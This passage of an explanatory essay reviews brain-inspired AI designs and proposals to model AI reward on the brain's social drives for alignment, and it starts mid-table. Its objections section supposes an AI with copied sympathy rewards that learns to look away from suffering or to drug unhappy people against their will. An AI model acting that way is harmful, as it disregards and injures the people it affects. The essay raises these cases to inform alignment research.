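| Build the design in a machine. | The hardware or training method removes the benefit. |
| Compare it with an equally tuned alternative. | The alternative does just as well. |
| Remove the borrowed feature and test again. | The improvement came from something else. |

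*From small brains to smart machines* shows how little of a circuit may carry over into an AI design. It describes an image classifier based on the worm's circuit for avoiding odours. The worm's sensory neurons became layers that extract features, its interneurons became layers that combine them, and its motor neurons became the output. But the layers were standard, and almost any image classifier extracts features, combines them and gives an answer. It is therefore hard to see what the worm's circuit contributed, even though the classifier did better than traditional ones on four sets of images.

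The last step matters even when a design works well. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Guan Wang and colleagues (2025) described a small network with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, inspired by the different timescales of processing in the brain. It scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested the model's parts separately and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The two-module design did little better than an ordinary network of similar size, and much of the improvement came from a loop that repeatedly refined the model's answer. According to ARC Prize, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau later built on this work with a single network about a quarter of the size, which scored about 45%.

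### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. They suggested that each cell of the second kind combines signals from several of the first. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun later trained similar networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them accordingly.

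The main advantage is that the network has far fewer numbers to learn. Suppose an image has 28 × 28 pixels and a layer has one unit for each pixel. Ignoring the edges of the image, the number of weights is:

| Design | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Every unit receives every pixel. | 614,656 |
| Each unit receives a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. | 7,056 |
| All units also share the same nine weights. | 9 |

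Engineers took the ideas of using small patches and repeating the same kind of detector across the scene from the visual cortex. But a brain has no known way to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others, so engineers added the exact weight sharing in the last row themselves. Backpropagation is also unlike anything known in the brain. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) explains that backpropagation has to send errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards, whereas synapses generally work in one direction.

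Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from 2012. Since about 2020, transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, have matched or beaten them on many tasks when trained on enough images. Transformers aren't built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, but can learn it from data. The borrowed idea was very valuable when data and computing power were scarcer, but it is less essential now. It is still probably the best example of a circuit finding that led to a successful design, and it came from recordings, without a map of the connections.

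### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

In temporal-difference learning, a program learns to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one:

error = reward + discount × next prediction − current prediction

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 follows it. The discount here is 1, to keep the sums simple. The program learns to predict the juice when the light comes on.

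| | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 1 | −1 |

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn to associate events. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found the pattern in the table. At first the neurons fired when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and their firing dipped if the juice didn't arrive. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the error signal from machine learning.

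The theory of temporal-difference learning passed from machine learning to neuroscience, although some histories suggest the reverse. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) says that this kind of learning drew directly on insights into animal behaviour and neural activity. It is right about behaviour, but the dopamine paper it cites appeared in 1997, nine years after Sutton published the method.

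In 2020, an idea from AI again led to a finding about the brain. Programmers had found that game-playing programs did better if they predicted a range of possible rewards instead of an average. Will Dabney and his colleagues looked for this in mice and found that some dopamine neurons behaved as if they expected more reward than others did.

### Replay

When a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus often repeat the patterns of activity they produced while it was exploring. This replay may help the brain to store memories without overwriting older ones. Reinforcement-learning programs do something similar when they store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. DeepMind used this technique, which it called biologically inspired, in its 2015 program that learned to play Atari games.

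Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for computers in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their recordings of replay in sleeping rats. The computer method also has a justification that doesn't depend on the brain. Successive frames of a game look almost the same, so a network that trains on them in order may adapt too much to whatever it has just seen. Drawing old experiences at random avoids this. The hippocampus often replays events in sequence, so the randomness that helps the program is not a distinctive feature of replay in the brain.

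Replay is now a standard technique, and researchers still look to the brain for better versions. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to have a fast memory for individual events and a slow one for general patterns, with replay passing information from one to the other. They hope this would let a system keep learning after release without forgetting what it learned before.

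### Searching for similar items like a fly

In *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (2017), Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned the fly's circuit for recognising smells into a search method. A search program can give every picture or document a short tag, so that similar items get similar tags, and compare the tags instead of the items. Programs had usually made each tag by mixing all the numbers describing an item into a few random combinations.

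The fly first adjusts the signals from about 50 types of smell receptor so that strong and weak whiffs of the same smell produce similar signals. It then spreads these signals across about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up around six inputs chosen roughly at random. Finally, an inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of the cells, which form the tag.

An invented fly has four types of receptor and six Kenyon cells, K1 to K6. Each cell adds the signals from the two receptor types shown in brackets, and the two most active cells form the tag.

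| Smell | Receptors | K1 (1+2) | K2 (1+3) | K3 (1+4) | K4 (2+3) | K5 (2+4) | K6 (3+4) | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe banana | 8, 2, 6, 0 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | K1, K2 |
| Older banana | 7, 3, 6, 0 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6 | K1, K2 |
| Vinegar | 1, 7, 0, 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 15 | 8 | K3, K5 |

The two bananas get the same tag even though their signals differ slightly, and vinegar gets a completely different one.

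On standard collections of images and words, the fly's method found similar items more accurately than the usual one, especially when the tags were short. Dasgupta and his colleagues tested its features separately. Using only a few inputs per cell mainly saved computation, while spreading the signals across many cells and keeping only the most active ones improved accuracy. The comparison was not quite equal, because a fly tag also has to record which cells were active.

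This method is a good example of abstraction because it needs the fly's general plan but not its exact wiring. Consistent with this, Liu found that rewiring the inputs to the Kenyon cells in a model of the fly's smell memory made no clear difference at 99% of the parameter settings. Later researchers improved the method by making the connections learnable, and others used a similar circuit to represent the meanings of words. The method doesn't seem to have replaced those used in large search systems, which mostly rely on networks of links between neighbouring items and on learned ways to compress data.

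### Grid cells and navigation

A grid cell fires when a rat reaches any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal track its position by adding up its movements.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind gave a network the speed and direction of a simulated rat and trained it to reproduce the activity of cells that signal the rat's place and heading. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity. The researchers then built the network into a program that had to find goals in virtual mazes. The program did better than those they compared it with, and it took shortcuts when new routes opened. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt performance more than silencing other units.

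This seemed to show both why brains have grid cells and how to use them in AI. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete questioned the explanation for the brain's grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most succeeded, but grid-like units appeared only with particular design choices. The most important choice was the pattern of place-cell activity that the network had to reproduce, and the patterns that worked were not very realistic. Tracking position therefore did not require grids, which arose largely from the designers' choices. Ben Sorscher and other researchers behind some of the earlier models replied that their theory had already predicted which choices would produce grids.

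The critique weakens the argument that evolution and training independently found the same best solution, which was the main reason to expect grid cells to help other navigation systems. It does not show that DeepMind's program navigated badly or that grid-like units were useless to it. Engineers do not seem to have widely adopted grid-like units.

### Networks wired like brains

Engineers could also try copying a circuit's wiring directly, without first abstracting a design from it, and training the resulting network. They would then need to test whether it learns better than a network with random wiring.

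Two studies in 2021 found little or no advantage. In *Bio-instantiated recurrent neural networks*, Goulas, Damicelli and Hilgetag built networks with the wiring of human, macaque and marmoset brains. The networks had to repeat a sequence of numbers, or judge whether a number matched an earlier one. They learned no faster and performed no better than networks with shuffled connections, and they did worse with one of the three ways of setting the initial weights. But the brain maps used in the study showed only connections between whole regions. The researchers represented each region by four neurons and had to invent the wiring between individual neurons, so the result is only weak evidence about detailed connectomes.

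*The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* (Pircher et al., 2021) based a network on a map of individual neurons from a male worm. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy, roughly the same as a random reference network. Worms don't need to read digits, so there was perhaps little reason to expect their wiring to help with this task.

Some later successes lack the right comparison. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a network with the wiring of a fly larva's brain, kept that wiring fixed and trained only the output. It classified 58% of small colour photographs correctly, compared with 52% for a simple network of another design. They didn't test a rewired version of the larva network, so we can't tell whether the larva's particular connections caused the higher score.

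McAllister, Houghton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function*, compared fly wiring with random wiring that was equally sparse. The fly networks were more robust to missing neurons and changed settings. The researchers traced this to the unusually large number of neurons that connect to themselves, which they showed was enough to explain the effect. This explanation is more useful to an engineer than the comparison alone, because adding self-connections to a random network is much easier than copying a fly's wiring.

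The strongest result in favour of real wiring comes from *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026). They turned the male fly's nervous system into a network of 166,700 units and 25.6 million connections. They discarded the synapse counts and transmitters, gave every connection a random starting weight and trained all the weights. In the control networks, each neuron had the same number of input and output partners as in the fly, but almost all the partners were different.

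One task was to add two numbers whose sum was at most 100. The other was to match English descriptions to sequences of touch and movement in the fly's legs, such as pressure on one leg followed by movement of another.

| Task | Fly wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 93% | 68% |
| Matching descriptions, four arrangements of inputs and outputs | 62% | 44% |
| Matching descriptions, one arrangement with 20 rewirings | 71% | 47% on average, 59% at best |

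This is much better evidence than a comparison with an unrelated network, and training ran far longer than the ten steps in Dhiman's study. But Cho and colleagues used the same training settings for every wiring, so the rewired networks might have done better with settings chosen for them. The rewiring also reduced the share of connections that are matched by one running in the opposite direction, from 30% in the fly to about 0.5%. If these two-way connections explain the advantage, an engineer could add them to any network. A control that preserved them would show whether anything else about the fly's wiring matters.

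Even if the advantage is real, it does not make the fly's wiring a good design for these tasks. The network had 25.6 million trained weights and still got 7% of simple additions wrong. A useful design would have to beat the best ordinary network as well as a scrambled version of itself.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this standard. Its FlyVision network keeps some general features of the fly's visual system, such as separate pathways modelled on those for light and dark, but leaves out the individual connections. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, FlyVision recognised 66% of pictures, compared with 69% for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. It had a third as many parameters as ResNet18 but needed about four times as many operations. It was slightly better than ResNet18 at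 classifying chest X-rays.

ResNet18 dates from 2015 and was not designed to be especially small. MobileNetV2, which Google designed for phones in 2018, gets about 72% on ImageNet with roughly as many parameters as FlyVision and less than a tenth as many operations. The comparison isn't exact because the two networks were trained differently, but it suggests that engineers have not yet learned from the fly how to make a small network efficient.

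### Does AI still need neuroscience?

Researchers who want to use neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to study the brain, call their field NeuroAI. In a 2022 statement, Zador and 26 colleagues, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They argue that animals learn quickly because evolution has given them useful circuits to start with, and that AI could start from similar ones.

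Zador and colleagues make similar arguments about data and energy in their 2026 roadmap, which came out of a workshop of about 70 people. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a few examples. A brain runs on about 20 watts and would take about 285,000 years to use the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model. One long-term goal is a supercomputer that does the work of today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt.

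The energy comparison is weakened by the fact that one trained model can serve many people. Shared among a billion users, 50 gigawatt-hours is 50 watt-hours each, or what a brain uses in two and a half hours. Running the model takes additional energy, but the brain's figure also leaves out the evolution that shaped it, which the roadmap likens to countless rounds of training. The argument is more persuasive for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

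Sceptics point out that transformers, the most successful recent design, owe little to brain circuits. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* explains that transformers lack the internal loops that let a brain keep track of time. A transformer's "attention" calculates how strongly each word relates to every other word, which is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention. It also requires multiplying one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons. Gershman (2024) concludes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers, and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

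The 2026 roadmap nevertheless counts transformers among neuroscience's successes, because their attention selects relevant inputs as the cortex does. Its first author, Anthony Zador, had been more doubtful in 2024, when he told Middlebrooks in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* that transformers were "almost a counterexample" and owed their success to how well they suit modern graphics chips. He also admitted that, until he tried ChatGPT, he had believed no language model could be any good without experience of the physical world. That change of mind is a reason to be cautious about the roadmap's claims that bigger versions of current designs will not close the remaining gaps.

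Lists of ideas that AI has borrowed from neuroscience also need checking. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* says that dropout, which switches off random units during training, drew on the random behaviour of neurons. But when its inventors described the method at length in 2014, they said it was motivated by a theory about sexual reproduction, in which genes have to work well with a changing set of partners.

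A more modest view is that neuroscience mainly gives engineers problems to solve and limits to work within. The embodied Turing test, for example, specifies what a machine should be able to do but not how. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that of the vast number of possible designs, probably few would produce general intelligence, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one example known to work. But getting a design from a recording or a wiring diagram requires an idea about what the circuit computes, and that idea may itself come from engineering, as it did with dopamine.

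The historical cases fit this modest view best. Convolution came from a very general description of a circuit. Temporal-difference learning came from animal behaviour and was linked to dopamine later. The fly's search method shows that a detailed circuit can still lead to something new, though the method has had little practical effect so far.

### Misunderstood or merely unhelpful?

When a brain-inspired design fails, the researchers may have misunderstood the circuit, or they may have understood it but it doesn't help a machine. Etter thinks failures often reflect limits in our understanding of the brain. That may be true, but people can use this explanation to excuse any failure.

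When a design based on a brain circuit doesn't improve a machine, the account of what the circuit computes may be wrong, or the problem may lie in how it was translated into the design. Researchers can distinguish these by testing the account in the animal. If it also fails to predict what happens there, for example when experimenters silence some of the neurons, the account is probably wrong. If it predicts those results well, the problem lies in the translation.

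Spikes are a clear case of the second kind. Neuroscientists have no doubt that most neurons in the human brain communicate by spikes, or that sending few of them saves energy. But ordinary graphics chips are built for dense calculations and gain little from spikes. Engineers have made special chips that compute only when a spike arrives, but the 2022 NeuroAI statement acknowledged that these had no "killer application". They used less energy but were harder to train and much less useful. Better training methods could make them more useful without any new discoveries about neurons.

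Wiring length is another constraint on the fly's brain. A fly has to grow and maintain every connection, so it has good reason to keep most of them short. In a simulation, a long connection uses no more resources than a short one. The freely rewired networks that Correig-Fraga and colleagues tested scored 70% at recognising shapes, compared with 64% for the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring might become useful on a chip where long wires take up space and power.

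Grid cells are harder to classify. Researchers have recorded them in great detail but disagree about why brains have them, so engineers can't yet tell which kinds of machine should benefit from copying them.

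## Reward circuits as a guide to aligning AI

Temporal-difference learning lets a program learn to predict reward, but someone still has to decide what to reward. In chess, that can be winning. Writing a reward that would make an AI system care about people is much harder. This is part of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

People often care about one another, so their brains must produce this motive. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, want neuroscientists to find out how. In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely learned how to build and train networks but have neglected the question of what signals should train them. He thinks they have more to learn from the brain about those signals.

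### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part has to learn before it is useful. In the third part of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he puts more than 90% of the human brain in the learning subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Like an untrained artificial network, these regions produce nothing useful at birth, and they improve with experience.

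The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes largely specify how it works. It controls innate reactions such as vomiting and goosebumps, and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are why humans learn to seek social status and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though they have similar kinds of cortex.

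The steering subsystem has its own simple senses. For example, a mouse's brainstem can detect a dark shape expanding overhead and make the mouse run. The genes could not have connected this escape circuit to the neurons that represent birds in the visual cortex, because learning determines which neurons those are.

Compassion raises the same difficulty. A reward for a friend's happiness has to depend on neurons that represent the friend, but the genes can't specify which neurons those are. Byrnes answers that the brain contains many learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each one learns which thoughts tend to come just before a particular signal in the steering subsystem.

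### How compassion might work

Byrnes sets out a possible circuit for compassion in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Here is how it might work in a child with a friend called Zoe:

1. Innate detectors in the child's brainstem respond to faces and voices. They turn on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".
2. A predictor learns which thoughts precede this signal. Eventually the thought of Zoe can turn it on when she isn't there.
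3. Another predictor learns from the child's own pleasure and displeasure. It comes to recognise the activity in the cortex that goes with each feeling.
4. The child sees Zoe crying. The person signal briefly draws attention away from the child's own body, and the cortex settles on the feeling that best fits Zoe, which is distress.
5. The predictor trained on the child's own feelings responds to this distress. Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the distress as Zoe's.
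6. The steering subsystem sends a negative reward, and the child learns to do things that make Zoe feel better.

The predictor in step 5 stops learning while the child's attention is on Zoe. Otherwise it would learn that this pattern in the cortex often occurs when the child is comfortable, and would stop responding to the pattern.

A simplified formula for the reward is:

reward = relationship × importance × how the other person seems to feel

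The relationship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Importance depends on how alert the encounter makes us. With some invented numbers, this is how we would react to three people in equal distress:

| Person | Relationship | Importance | Seems to feel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Boss we like | +1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| Enemy | −1 | 1 | −2 | +2 |

The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks it also explains why people want to be liked. We often notice how others feel when they make eye contact or speak to us. At those moments they are usually thinking about us, so we may learn to want them to feel good about us.

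Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the person signal is in one part of the hypothalamus, and does not know which neurons distinguish friends from enemies. Evidence from animals is ambiguous. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits the theory, but Byrnes points out that they might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

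### The variety of cells in the deep brain

One argument for the two subsystems comes from atlases that sort the mouse brain's cells by their gene activity. The work covered 32 million cells and found more than 5,300 types (Siegel, 2023, *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain*). Fei Chen and Evan Macosko led the team behind one of these atlases, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), they compare the variety of neurons across regions and report the most variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same types.

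They describe the difference with a power law:

number of types = constant × (number of neurons)^k

The exponent k is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, for instance, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko suggest that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying a general-purpose design, much as engineers add parameters to a network. But each innate behaviour needs its own specialised parts.

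This is reasonable evidence that the deep brain contains a lot of innate machinery, but weak evidence about what the machinery does. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, so these regions could contain thousands of cell types even if only a few were involved in reward, and even fewer in kindness. The uniformity of the cortex also doesn't show that it starts without innate organisation, because genes could wire similar cells together in specific ways. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping them write the paper, so it isn't independent support for him.

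### Evidence closer to function

Experiments that stimulate neurons are more informative. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, or made them feel something like isolation. Stimulating the deep brain in people has caused shame, despair and extreme generosity. As with any stimulation experiment, though, the same feelings might normally arise in another way.

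Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes evidence that such circuits may signal a social need to dopamine areas, much as other circuits signal hunger. This is close to what the theory requires, but it doesn't show that a mouse finds another's happiness rewarding, because a lonely mouse that seeks company is meeting its own need.

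Songbirds provide evidence that rewards can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it, although these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. The brain can therefore compare behaviour with a learned standard and use the result as a reward, though not necessarily through the predictors that Byrnes proposes.

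### Mapping brains for alignment

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a roadmap whose authors include Marblestone, evaluates eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to work out the brain's reward functions. Others include training AI on recordings of brain activity, simulating whole brains, and using neuroscience's methods to inspect artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues say many of these proposals are at a very early stage.

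In 2025 Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, proposed a five-year, $150 million programme to map the brains of five small mammals:

- a male and a female mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pair bonds
- a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies

The programme would release a pilot map of about ten cubic millimetres in its first year and a complete male mouse brain by the end of its second. It would label the reward circuits in the third year and add the other species in the fourth. It would spend about $50 million on equipment and $100 million on running costs.

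The plan depends on making maps much more cheaply. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, and older estimates put the cost of mapping one in the billions of dollars. Andrew Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, is developing a method that expands the tissue so that fine details are visible under a light microscope. It also marks neurons with molecular barcodes, which should make them easier to trace. Unlike electron microscopy, the method can show which molecules are at a synapse, so it might fill some of the gaps in existing maps.

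In Patel's later interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone said that E11 Bio and others were trying to reduce the cost of mapping a mouse brain to the low tens of millions of dollars. Philanthropists had paid for E11 Bio's work so far, and the US National Science Foundation had invited proposals for "Tech Labs" that might fund a complete mouse map. Marblestone thought a wider effort, including the human steering subsystem, would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

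Comparing species is sensible, but Marblestone and Payne would map only one vole, one tree shrew and one mole-rat. As with the fly's compass, differences between two maps can come from the individuals or the mapping software rather than the species. Voles and mole-rats also differ in much besides their social lives. It might be better to compare the prairie vole with the meadow vole, a close relative that doesn't usually form pair bonds.

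### From a map to a training signal

A map would be only the first step towards a reward that engineers could use.

| Question | What a map could show | What researchers would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals act as rewards? | which cells connect to dopamine neurons | Activate the cells whenever an animal makes a certain choice, and see whether it makes that choice more often. |
| What triggers them? | which senses and other regions supply those cells | Record the cells while the animal meets friends, strangers and objects. |
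| How do they attach to learned concepts? | where learned and innate circuits meet | Record possible predictors as the animal learns, then silence them. |
| Would they work in an AI system? | very little | Build the signal into an artificial learner and test it. |

Suppose a mouse learns that a tone means a companion is about to arrive. If Byrnes is right, a predictor should start responding to the tone, and the tone should start triggering the mouse's social signals. Silencing the predictor should stop the tone from triggering them, but the companion's smell or touch should still trigger them. If silencing had no effect, the brain might be linking the tone to those signals in another way.

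Some evidence suggests that a social reward can work in a simple artificial learner. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) describes simulated agents that had to keep their own internal state in balance. The agents helped a partner when the partner's need also affected their own regulation, but not when they could only observe it. But the programmer supplied the partner's need directly, whereas an AI system dealing with people would have to work out what they need.

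In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that the reward behind sympathy also encourages people to ignore suffering. Suppose a child loses 2 points from Zoe's distress, 1 from the effort of comforting her, and 0.1 from the effort of looking away. If both actions end the unpleasant feeling, a child with no other motives will look away. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway, partly because they want others to admire them and partly because anxiety holds their attention. An engineer who copied only the sympathy reward could therefore build an AI that avoids learning about suffering.

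### Objections

The division between learning and steering resembles the old theory that a rational new brain sits on top of a reptilian one, but Byrnes calls that theory "rubbish" and says his division does not depend on it. Both of his subsystems are ancient, and he thinks even flies have versions of them. But the boundary between them may be less clear than he suggests. For example, Chen and Macosko accept that the steering subsystem changes at puberty, and compare this to updating a setting in a program. The proposal could still work with an unclear boundary, as long as innate circuits calculate much of the reward, but a map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would then miss part of the calculation.

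Another objection is that humans are a poor model for safe AI because they fight wars and favour their own groups. Mineault and colleagues reply that engineers could copy only the helpful parts. In the formula for compassion, an engineer could remove spite by fixing the relationship at +1. But the system would then never come to treat anyone as an enemy, so someone could manipulate it by pretending to be upset. Sympathy alone might also motivate drugging unhappy people against their will, which Byrnes thinks the desire for approval normally discourages. Engineers would need to know how the drives work together before choosing which to copy.

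The most serious objection is that today's leading AI systems don't learn this way. Large language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further, partly on people's judgements of their answers. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come instead from systems that learn continually by trial and error, with an explicit reward function. Marblestone is less certain, and accepts that if language models are enough to reach general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. The objection has grown stronger since Byrnes set out his theory in 2022, because language models have become far more capable.

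Some of the theory might still apply. Developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and use its predictions as rewards. A reward model is a little like a thought assessor, so it might help to know how the brain stops its predictors from going wrong. Chen and Macosko also suggest that AI may need many competing drives, as animals have. This is untested, and their own examples show that people with such drives still become addicted to drugs and eat too much sugar.

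There may not be much time for this research either. Marblestone told Patel that it would have little practical value if AI transformed the world by about 2027, though he estimated that this would take closer to ten years.

### Which brain knowledge is safer to seek?

Byrnes would like neuroscientists to understand the social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem long before they understand the cortex's learning algorithm. If they understood the cortex first, people could use its algorithm to build extremely capable AI, and might then want to give it compassion without knowing how. Some highly capable people seem to lack normal compassion, which suggests that intelligence doesn't produce it automatically.

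He supports connectomics because he expects it to help explain the drives much more than the cortex's learning algorithm. A map of an adult's cortex mainly shows what the cortex has learned, and a trained network's weights likewise don't directly reveal the algorithm that trained it. Genes determine more of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a map of those regions should reveal more of the original design.

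Marblestone's case for connectomics weakens this argument. He told Patel that a connectome would help narrow down theories of how the cortex learns, for example by showing whether different areas have the same wiring. If he is right, a map of a whole brain could speed up the discovery that Byrnes wants to delay. To avoid this, researchers could map only the steering subsystem, as Marblestone suggests doing in humans to save money. But this would leave out most of the predictors, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem.

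Knowledge of innate drives could also make AI more capable. Byrnes expects a general learner to need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate tendency to pay attention to people. Marblestone thinks a capable AI would need far fewer drives than one with human-like ethics, so most discoveries about the steering subsystem should be more useful for alignment than for capabilities. That seems plausible, though a detailed account of human drives could help companies exploit them, as some already do with processed food and social media.

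Byrnes's preferred order matters most if powerful AI depends on discovering how the cortex learns. Companies are already building powerful AI without that knowledge, so holding back research on the cortex may not delay them much. Learning how social drives work could still be useful, but only if researchers can turn what they learn into a training signal that suits the systems companies build.
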